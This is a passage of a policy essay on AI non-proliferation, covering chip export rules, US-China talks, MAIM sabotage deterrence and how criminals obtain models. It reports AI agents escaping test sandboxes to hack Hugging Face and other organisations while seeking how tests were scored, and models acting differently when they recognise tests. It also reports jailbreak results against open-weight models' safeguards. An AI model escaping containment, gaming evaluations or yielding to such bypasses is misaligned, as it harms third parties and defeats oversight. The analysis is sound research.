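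It is hard to name a smaller state that both great powers would want to stop, as Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Chinese officials would probably dislike a Japanese frontier model, and American officials a Russian one, but each government might welcome the model that the other feared. No smaller state has a frontier model yet, so neither great power has had an ally become unmanageable because of AI.

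American leaders also believe they are winning. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump said the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that it would neither slow down nor share its lead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. According to Nuti, the United States was in a similar position in the 1950s, when it preferred strengthening its allies to making a deal with its rival.

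A country that leads in AI can still be vulnerable to it. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal in Australia. According to the Associated Press, the head of China's spy agency has warned that American models could turn software flaws into weapons against China's infrastructure. These incidents and the warning give the two governments good reason to talk to each other, but they concern American systems, so they are a weak argument for stopping Malaysia or France from building their own.

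### American threats and American sales

Smaller states depend even more on American technology for AI than they did for nuclear power, since every ambitious project outside the two great powers needs chips that Washington can withhold. By Miller's reasoning, a believable threat to withhold them should deter most governments. But American policy has changed too often for anyone to be sure what the threat is.

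The closest thing to a worldwide system of control was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It divided countries into three tiers:

- Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions.
- About 120 other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the UAE, had a national quota of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents up to 2027. Governments that signed agreements with Washington, and companies that met security conditions, could get more.
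- China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy essentially none.

The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule would have slowed middle-tier countries without stopping them. A country that put its whole quota into one project could have repeated the 2025 training run from the earlier example in about ten months.

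The rule was mainly about China. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo writes that its purpose was to keep Chinese firms from getting restricted chips anywhere. He traces the rule to an idea from researchers who wanted to prevent the misuse of AI in general, and says that by 2022 policymakers had turned that idea into a way to slow down China. The quotas would still have limited India and Poland however they used their chips, but mostly because those chips might end up serving Chinese customers.

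The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, after four months and two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*). By contrast, Congress had made the nuclear threats of the 1970s believable by writing them into law.

Since then, American policy has largely been to sell AI technology abroad. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export American AI in complete packages of chips, models and software, so that other countries would build on American technology and rely less on China's. In November 2025 the department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. That many chips would give each company about nine times the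 computing power that Mistral used to train Large 4.

The United States even lets Nvidia sell AI chips to China. In December 2025 Trump said the company could supply its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the proceeds, and these sales are still allowed under licence. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that in November 2026 he suggested Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

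### China's open models

China has fewer chips to sell, so it spreads models. People around the world, including at American firms, use its companies' cheap open-weight models, and its government presents this as generosity. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that in November 2025 Xi proposed a world organisation that would make AI a "public good for the international community". China launched the organisation in July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. Xi has since asked the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, to set up an open-source AI community.

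The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which works with Japan, Britain, Australia and others on AI supply chains. The United States is also under pressure to copy China's openness. The Associated Press reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the country needed more open-source models to counter China's. During the Cold War, according to Coe and Vaynman, each superpower avoided helping countries that the other was trying to keep from getting the bomb. The great powers are competing for the same customers in AI.

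### How profit changes the incentives

This competition is the sharpest difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Nuclear exporters made money from reactors and sometimes undercut one another, but nobody built an industry on selling bombs. In AI, the chips and models that bring in money and influence are the same ones a non-proliferation policy would withhold.

The result of the invented example changes if a great power gains 1 point from sales and its client's dependence instead of losing 1 point of influence.

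| What the two powers do | Result with nuclear weapons | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neither supplies its clients | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one supplies its clients | +2 for the supplier, −3 for its rival | +4 for the supplier, −3 for its rival |
| Both supply their clients | −1 each | +1 each |

With these numbers, the great powers are better off when both sell AI than when neither does, so they have nothing to collude about. The danger of misuse could change that. Suppose that supplying either power's clients costs both powers d points, because a powerful model might leak or a terrorist might use it. When both sell, each is left with

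1 − 2d

which is less than zero if d is more than 0.5. They would then gain by agreeing to stop, though each would still be tempted to cheat. If d were above 4, each would stop selling without any agreement. Real governments don't calculate like this, but the example shows what would have to change. They would have to come to see the spread of AI as more costly to themselves than the money and influence they get from it.

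Chinese officials may be starting to reconsider. Reddy writes that they have discussed with the country's AI companies whether to restrict overseas access to the most advanced models. Such restrictions would cut smaller states off from their easiest source of near-frontier models. China could impose them for its own reasons, without a treaty or American involvement, and they might affect smaller states more than anything the two governments have discussed so far.

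### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese officials said the two countries had agreed to pursue a dialogue on AI, but they made little progress on it over the summer.

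The talks became more concrete at the Washington summit in late September. The two governments published separate accounts, which an article in War on the Rocks (2026) compares. The American account announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and says the next exchange will take place by November. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The American account also announces a channel for the governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The Chinese account says the countries can continue their dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and that AI must stay under human control.

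The phrase about misuse is the closest either account comes to non-proliferation, and it mentions no countries or method. The plan for an incident channel is also vague. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, notes that the announcement gives no starting date and does not specify which incidents would count or what information the governments would share. Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought a likely case would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country.

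Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent's account, given to CNBC, of an understanding between the two leaders. Under it, people would take part in every military decision made with AI, and AI would not carry out major military actions by itself. The evidence for this agreement is Bessent's account, and VOA reports that it appears in none of the written statements released after the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports only that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control.

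The Chinese statement also promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue held its own session by the November deadline. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

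None of these joint steps restricts a third country. They have no enforcement or verification. War on the Rocks classifies them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary arrangements that help rivals avoid an accidental war.

The United States did restrict smaller states that month, but it acted alone. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. This newest American limit on smaller states is meant to hold back China by stopping Chinese firms from using data centres in those countries. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, Head Topics reports.

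### Whether the talks could lead to joint non-proliferation

The Cold War gives some reason to expect more. The superpowers set up a hotline for written messages in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It restricted nobody, but five years later they signed the NPT. Reddy suggests two modest next steps that could develop in a similar way. The two countries could agree on how to test models for dangerous abilities, and they could require companies to check the identity of anyone who uses the most capable models. If American and Chinese officials agreed on which abilities were too dangerous to sell anonymously, they would have the beginnings of a common export rule, which they could later press other countries to adopt.

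Many people in Washington think rivalry rules this out. David Sacks, one of Trump's top AI advisers, says China has already rejected slowing down and that its promises would be impossible to check. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks, but that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He told a panel covered by VOA that cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

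Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank near Washington, go further. They argue that China wants an agreement because it intends to cheat while American companies obey. They want the United States instead to use its control of chips and manufacturing tools to deny AI technology to China and its partners. They note that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section in which they call verification almost impossible. In another section, they base their claim about China's intentions mostly on its record in trade agreements.

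These objections apply mainly to agreements in which the United States and China limit their own AI. Dodge and Hochberg's main historical cases are German rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet arms control, and in both a government had promised to limit its own weapons. Under the NPT, the Soviet Union helped stop other states from getting nuclear weapons, which it wanted to do anyway. A joint policy against smaller states would require each great power to check only that its rival was not supplying forbidden customers, which would be easier than inspecting the rival's laboratories. Anyone can see when a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, and a large shipment of chips usually leaves some trace, though smuggling would still be a problem.

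The others-only version is therefore easier to verify than a halt, but neither government has shown much sign of wanting it. China would have to give up its claim to be the country that shares AI with the rest of the world. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules bound its own companies. American companies would lose customers, and Trump has said he opposes any rules that would stifle the technology.

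Cooperation on nuclear weapons is also weakening. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the whole non-proliferation system. The paper adds that Russia and China now obstruct sanctions they once supported.

A joint campaign to stop smaller states from building frontier AI is unlikely in the next two or three years. A disaster could change that quickly, especially if investigators traced it to an open-weight model or to a customer neither government had checked. Even then, the great powers would probably begin by limiting the publication of weights and anonymous access. Those limits would deal with the immediate danger and require them to give up much less than refusing to sell chips to whole countries would.

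## Are the great powers themselves the source of dangerous AI?

The accidents that most alarmed governments in 2026 involved American AI companies. Even if the United States and China had strictly enforced a ban on frontier AI in every other country, it would not have prevented any of these accidents.

Critics of the others-only version can argue that the more capable an AI system is, the more dangerous it is. Because the most capable systems come from two countries, a rule that binds only the other countries leaves most of the danger in place. On this view, the main threat is vertical proliferation.

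Several recent writers locate the danger in the great powers themselves. In *Statement*, which the Future of Life Institute published during September's UN General Assembly, Aguirre (2026) warns of "the uncontrollable AI systems that Silicon Valley is racing to build". Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, blames both governments for putting national advantage ahead of safety, and calls the big American technology companies "the true ground zero of the geopolitical AI arms race". He says the two countries accounted for more than 70 percent of the world's AI investment in 2025 and 80 percent of its breakthrough research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that an American attempt to win such a race could end in defeat, war or loss of control. None of these writers is mainly discussing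 non-proliferation, but if they are right, a policy aimed only at other countries has the wrong target.

Danger plausibly rises with capability, though the link is loose. A more capable system can work longer without help, do more damage if someone misuses it, and make mistakes that its developers find harder to spot. Frontier developers also encounter each new ability before anyone has prepared for it, whereas a country that builds a similar model two years later can learn from their accidents. But a weaker model with poor safeguards may be more dangerous than a stronger one with good safeguards, and a lot depends on how many copies are running and what they can access.

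The argument covers four dangers. Developers could lose control of a system, competition could lead them to neglect safety, rival armed forces could use AI against each other, and the country with the best AI could dominate the rest.

### Loss of control

Developers train a model partly by rewarding behaviour that looks like what they want, but the model may learn to get the reward in some other way. Rendall and colleagues add that rewards shape what a system does without revealing why. A system with unwanted goals could therefore behave well in tests but differently afterwards. Frontier models can now often recognise when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour as a result.

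In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

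Other AI companies have had cases like OpenAI's. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests with faulty settings, dating back to April. Code from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta has also said that its models hacked outside organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. VOA reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal in Australia. Australia is a smaller state that had no part in building the agent, and in September it was one of twenty countries that joined the European Union in calling for international oversight of frontier AI.

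These incidents fall well short of a permanent loss of control, and human mistakes contributed to some of them. But agents from leading companies took actions that their developers had not authorised and that affected people who had nothing to do with the tests. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack it suffered before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

The evidence about superintelligence is much weaker, because nobody has built it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also cite a 2023 review of the evidence, which concluded that it was hard to be very confident either that such AI poses a large risk to humanity's survival or that it poses none. The incidents of 2026 are a reason to take the possibility more seriously, but they don't show how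 likely it is.

### Racing and safety work

Careful development takes longer, so a developer who fears losing the race has a reason to skip tests. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, believes companies are already cutting corners on safety and security. He expects the consequences to grow from faulty consumer products to catastrophic failures as the systems improve. His paper is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House.

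Governments might accept even larger risks than companies. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival.

How much risk a government would accept depends on how bad it thinks losing would be. Suppose it values winning safely at 100 and a catastrophe at 0. A government that rushes beats a careful rival, but if the winner rushed, its system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives the government's expected result when it values a safe win by the rival at 20 and at 80.

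| The government's choice | Rival's win worth 20: rival careful | Rival's win worth 20: rival rushes | Rival's win worth 80: rival careful | Rival's win worth 80: rival rushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 60 | 16 | 90 | 64 |
| Rush | 80 | 48 | 80 | 72 |

A government that dreads losing will rush no matter what its rival does, although both would be better off if both were careful (60 each instead of 48). A government that could live with losing will be careful as long as it expects its rival to be careful too. Two countries can then end up in a race neither wanted because of what they believe about each other.

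Rendall and colleagues fear that this is happening. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks "US-associated actors" created and spread almost all of the story that it is. But they add that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. American policy doesn't look like an all-out race either, since Washington lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers. Capri, however, treats the two governments as equally committed to winning.

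Much of the competition is between American companies, and some of their leaders seem to want relief from it. The Straits Times reports that in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk of xAI, called for slower development. Smaller states face less competitive pressure because they have no realistic chance of winning. A country that expects to finish two years behind gains little by skipping tests to finish a month earlier.

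### Military use between rivals

Capri describes military AI as a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. He reports that both countries are producing more drone swarms and ground robots designed to make decisions without human input, including decisions to kill.

AI could also make a crisis between the two countries harder to manage. Governments can't count AI capability by satellite as they can missiles and aircraft, so they may disagree about who is stronger, and both may expect to win. Rendall and colleagues add that faster weapons leave leaders less time to think, and that a government might not know its rival had already weakened it through secret cyberattacks. They also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories and disputed status, more likely to turn into war.

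Experts disagree about how much of this a race would cause. In a collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period of uncertainty before AI reaches human level, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it. James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that AI will let either country safely attack the other, because a nuclear power can hide, move and disguise its weapons, and an attacker could never properly rehearse destroying them all. A third contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders who think a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm them may attack even if that belief is false.

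The great powers are less clearly the source of danger from military AI than from loss of control. Many AI weapons don't need a frontier model. Russia and Ukraine, both smaller states in AI, have used drones that can steer themselves to a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Rendall and colleagues argue that a weak state may also be more tempted than a strong one to let a computer decide on a nuclear launch, because a country that is losing ground has more reason to fear that its leaders won't have time to respond. But a war between the United States and China would probably be far worse than one between smaller states, and only these two could go to war over the race for the best AI.

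### Domination by the leader

Domination is the danger most likely to increase if only the great powers were allowed to build advanced AI. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as living under someone's unchecked power to interfere, even if that person never uses it. A country whose government, army and companies all depended on AI that a foreign power could switch off would be dominated in this sense, even if that power were friendly.

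*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes how this might happen on a much larger scale. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the country with the best systems will also improve them fastest, so its lead will keep growing and could eventually give it a decisive advantage over every other country. The paper predicts that a race between the superpowers will end in one country's dominance, in loss of control of AI, or in a major war started by the country falling behind.

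A smaller state's remaining option in this model is to ally itself with one of the superpowers, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, that superpower would have to win the race, keep control of its AI and avoid a devastating war. Even then, the smaller state could do nothing if the superpower later violated its sovereignty.

The argument against a monopoly shared by the United States and China is that smaller states would have to give up any chance of building powerful AI in return for safety from dangers that come mostly from the two countries demanding this. Each might stop the other from abusing its position, and a smaller state could play one against the other. But the two powers could also divide the world between them, and jointly denying AI to everyone else would be a step in that direction. Their own citizens would not be safe either. Rendall and colleagues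 warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power inside the United States.

This argument depends on the leader's advantage growing without limit. If it does, a French or Korean model two years behind the frontier would give its owner little protection, so allowing smaller states to build such models would not solve the problem. If progress levels off earlier, a decent national model might be enough to keep a country's government and companies running when relations with Washington or Beijing break down. The ability to build AI is therefore most useful against milder forms of domination. Fearon's view of nuclear deterrence also suggests that the leader could not safely invade Russia, France or India, but this deterrence would not protect Germany or Brazil, which have no nuclear weapons.

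### What the accident record can prove

The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that frontier systems can be dangerous, but not that the companies building them are careless. No smaller state has a comparable system, so none could have had a comparable incident, and the record doesn't show whether smaller states would handle such systems more safely.

The record also depends on who discloses what. Anthropic and Meta reported their own incidents, and investigators wrote detailed accounts of OpenAI's. A developer in another country might have said nothing. The Straits Times names only American companies, even though Chinese models are not far behind. Chinese companies may have been more careful or luckier, their systems may not yet be capable of causing such incidents, or they may have kept quiet. The public record doesn't show which, so it supports the case against the United States better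 than the case against both great powers.

Leading American developers are unusually open in some ways. They publish long safety reports and let outsiders test their models. Much of the evidence against them comes from their own documents, including a report on GPT-6 Astra that Rendall and colleagues cite when discussing models that can tell they are being tested. But outside testing hasn't prevented the accidents, some of which happened during tests. Aguirre concludes that nobody can trust these companies to regulate themselves, and notes that a UN scientific panel has described current safeguards as "unravelling".

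#### A late entrant in a hurry

A newcomer might be more reckless because it would have fewer safety researchers and less experience, and it might skip precautions to catch up. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at human-level AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They also describe the "unilateralist's curse", which means that when many actors can each do something dangerous, the least cautious one decides what happens to everyone. Most of the 72 projects had no prospect of getting the computing power a frontier model needs, but their number shows that the ambition is widespread.

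A rough calculation shows how much a single newcomer could matter. Suppose the great powers have ten frontier projects between them, each with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 percent

If a smaller state adds an eleventh project that is five times as risky, the total becomes

1 − 0.99¹⁰ × 0.95 ≈ 14.1 percent

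Stopping the newcomer would remove about a third of the danger, roughly as much as halving the risk at each of the ten existing projects. The newcomer matters a great deal if it is as reckless as assumed and reaches the frontier, but no smaller state is likely to get there in the next three years. Until one does, nearly all the danger in this calculation comes from the ten existing projects.

Under a joint halt, a government that secretly kept building AI would have no competitors and might hope to gain a decisive advantage, which is a much greater temptation than finishing third in an open race. It would also have to hide its work from inspectors and outside testers. The late-entrant objection is therefore a good reason to include smaller states in a halt, but a weaker reason to restrain them while the great powers keep building.

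### Old and new nuclear states

The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan had a similar disagreement about nuclear weapons in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Waltz thought new nuclear states would be about as careful as the old ones. He argued that any government can see that a nuclear war would destroy it, and that even a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack. He therefore thought the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world more peaceful.

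Sagan replied that the organisations that control nuclear weapons often fail to do what would be rational for their country. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it becomes stronger, or follow routines that leave their weapons exposed. Complex systems also have accidents that nobody foresaw. He expected these problems to be worse in new nuclear states, where civilians might have less control over the army and governments might have less money for safety.

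But Sagan did not think the old nuclear states were safe. His earlier book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) is a study of American accidents and near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, thinking it was an intruder, and a faulty alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin sent pilots running to planes armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan could write that book because the United States had a large arsenal, decades of records and some willingness to release them. The accident record for AI is mostly American for the same reasons.

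Waltz's argument applies only partly to AI. Fear of retaliation might stop a government from using AI to attack another country, whether it acquired the technology early or late. But deterrence works by influencing choices, and a government that is rational about war could still have a laboratory that loses control of an AI system by mistake.

Sagan's argument carries over better because it is about accidents and organisations. It applies to OpenAI as much as to a future laboratory in Seoul or Abu Dhabi, and it partly supports the fear of a hurried newcomer. But a country that builds its first bomb today is using a design from the 1940s, and the established nuclear powers have had eighty years to learn how to handle their weapons. Frontier AI, by contrast, changes every few months, so experience goes out of date quickly. The established AI builders are handling systems that nobody has handled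 before, while a newcomer a few years behind would be working with abilities that others already understood.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If the great powers could keep each other in check, the world might need outside controls only on everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues propose something close to this, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

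Their reasoning starts from the domination danger. No great power can safely let a rival be the only one with superintelligence, and a promise to use it peacefully would not be believable. Each will therefore watch the other's projects and disable any that come close to succeeding. A government might begin with cyberattacks and bomb data centres if those failed. Since each government knows this, neither should try to build superintelligence first. They mainly want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human researchers, because it is the most likely route both to a sudden lead and to loss of control.

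Hendrycks and his colleagues think this deterrence will arise by itself but needs work to stay stable. They want the two governments to tell each other what would provoke sabotage, agree on ways to inspect data centres, and build the largest ones far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence only in part, because states threaten to stop a project before it can do harm rather than to retaliate after an attack, as under mutual assured destruction. That makes it more like the American strikes on Iran's nuclear plants than the Cold War balance.

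#### Seeing what the rival is doing

Jason Ross Arnold makes the most serious criticism in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Deterrence requires each country to know how close the other is to superintelligence, but the things spies can count most easily, such as chips and data centres, may not show this. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model whose quality surprised senior American officials, partly because it relied on better methods rather than a huge number of chips.

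A government could overlook a rival's breakthrough and lose everything, or it could mistake a large commercial cloud project for a bid for superintelligence and attack it. If two rivals each fear that the other is about to attack, both have a reason to attack first. Arnold adds that spying on a laboratory to monitor its progress is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its secrets, so monitoring could speed up the race.

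#### Whether the threat would deter

Critics also doubt that sabotage is frightening enough. A country that gives up its project loses the project, and a country that suffers sabotage loses the project too, so it might as well try. Say a project has a chance s of escaping sabotage, and success is worth V. Trying is then worthwhile unless failure carries an extra penalty P, beyond the loss of the project, such that

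P > s × V ÷ (1 − s)

With a 10 percent chance of escape, the penalty must be more than a ninth of the value of success. If success means dominating the world, that is a very large penalty.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and that other countries could keep raising the pressure. They also think the threat could steer a rival away from the riskiest methods without stopping its project completely. This answer is reasonable if the aim is delay, as they say it is. They hope the arrangement will last for some years, until governments can agree on something easier to verify.

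Analysts agree less about speed and red lines. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. They also argue that vague limits can still deter, since no country has tested how large a cyberattack would provoke American nuclear retaliation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compare the proposal with nuclear deterrence and find it less dependable, partly because a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja say this matters little when the purpose is to disable a project rather than take revenge.

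They answer the complaint that sabotage could start a war by saying that the race creates this risk whether or not anyone adopts their proposal. That is partly true, but a government may be more willing to sabotage data centres once it has prepared to do so and told its rival. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of loss of control as moderate in a world of mutual sabotage threats and high if an American project races ahead. The threats might therefore make the great powers less likely to lose control of AI, but they would leave a serious risk of war.

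Researchers at RAND have suggested gentler alternatives. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States and its AI industry harder to disrupt, so that an attack would achieve less and a rival's breakthrough would be less frightening. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines this resilience with mutual restraint. Both ideas would reduce the pressure to strike first, but neither would stop a developer from losing control of its own system.

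#### Third countries and thieves

Smaller states can't rely on this arrangement to protect them, and they might also upset it. Hendrycks and Khoja note that Russia, whose AI programme is weak, might prefer an outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying the leaders' systems. In that case a smaller state would start the war because of the great powers' race.

MAIM also makes it harder to decide how secure the laboratories should be. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and other private groups from stealing a model, yet weak enough for a rival government to see inside and sabotage the work. If a laboratory left an opening for Chinese or American spies, skilled criminals might find it too.

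## Are criminals and terrorists the main proliferation risk?

Criminals and terrorists are the people most likely to use AI to cause harm on purpose, and some criminals already do. They rent, download or steal models rather than train frontier models themselves, and the developer is nearly always an American or Chinese company. Stopping smaller states from building frontier AI would leave most of these routes open.

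The best-known plan for keeping AI from criminals and terrorists is the non-proliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI will let small groups do what once took a government or a team of specialists. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult also tried to make anthrax, but it used a vaccine strain that is harmless to people. A competent microbiologist would have spotted the mistake, and a capable AI model might too. A contagious virus could be far worse than either because it spreads by itself.

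Another of their examples is a cyberattack on digital thermostats. A hacker who forced enough of them to switch on and off every few minutes could cause power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

### Tracking chips, guarding weights and refusing requests

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three levers against rogue actors: tracking AI chips, protecting model weights, and building safeguards into the models that people use.

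To track chips, governments would license each sale and record the buyer and any planned transfer on the licence. Officials would visit data centres to check that the number of chips matched the number declared, and would verify that owners had destroyed the chips they reported as scrapped. A change to a chip's built-in software could allow it to estimate its location from the time signals take to arrive from several known places, and to shut down if it was in the wrong country.

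These measures would make it harder for a pariah state to train a model or run thousands of copies at once. They would do much less against a small group that already has a model, since one server is enough to run it. Some models even fit on the graphics cards in gaming computers, and officials could hardly track every one of those computers. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best models that fit on consumer graphics cards are a year or less behind the frontier.

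The second lever, protecting weights, is meant to stop well-funded terrorists from stealing a model and employees who might leak one out of conviction. Hendrycks and colleagues don't aim to secure American laboratories against Chinese intelligence, because they think that could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers the companies depend on. They are more worried about a company publishing a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction, because terrorists are much more likely than a rival superpower to use a biological weapon.

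Safeguards, the third lever, apply when someone uses a model. A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and check who its customers are, much as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens. But an attacker refused by one company can try another. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue. He wants the two countries to agree on common limits for cyber, chemical and biological requests, and to tell each other about people they catch trying to misuse a model.

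### How a model reaches a criminal

Paid access is the easiest route to block, because a company can see what its customers are doing. In 2026 Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic doesn't catch everyone, but it can use what it learns to improve its safeguards.

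None of this is possible once a company has published the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai trained its GLM-5.3 model to be good at cybersecurity, then delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen the safeguards because the model was so capable. The extra work seems to have achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no model to sell, got similar results with earlier Chinese models. Its report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that when DeepSeek V4-Pro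 refused a hacking task, the testers usually just had to ask again.

A thief could get a closed model before anyone had published an equivalent. Distillation is slower, but it can transfer abilities from a closed American model to an open Chinese one that anyone can download. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports a similar but unproven claim about Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by researchers at the security firm Graphistry. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled copies don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's cybersecurity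 abilities.

Falling costs make every route more useful. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Training is also getting cheaper, but it remains the slowest way for a small group to get a good model. By the earlier estimates, a gang with 16 high-end chips would have to wait three to eight years to train the equivalent of a 2025 frontier model, but it could download an equivalent model within months of the original's release.

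An attacker will use whichever route opens first. Suppose a new model can help with a dangerous attack, and a terrorist group would need 12 months to steal it, nine to find a way round the safeguards on paid access, and five to download an open-weight equivalent. The group waits

min(12, 9, 5) = 5 months

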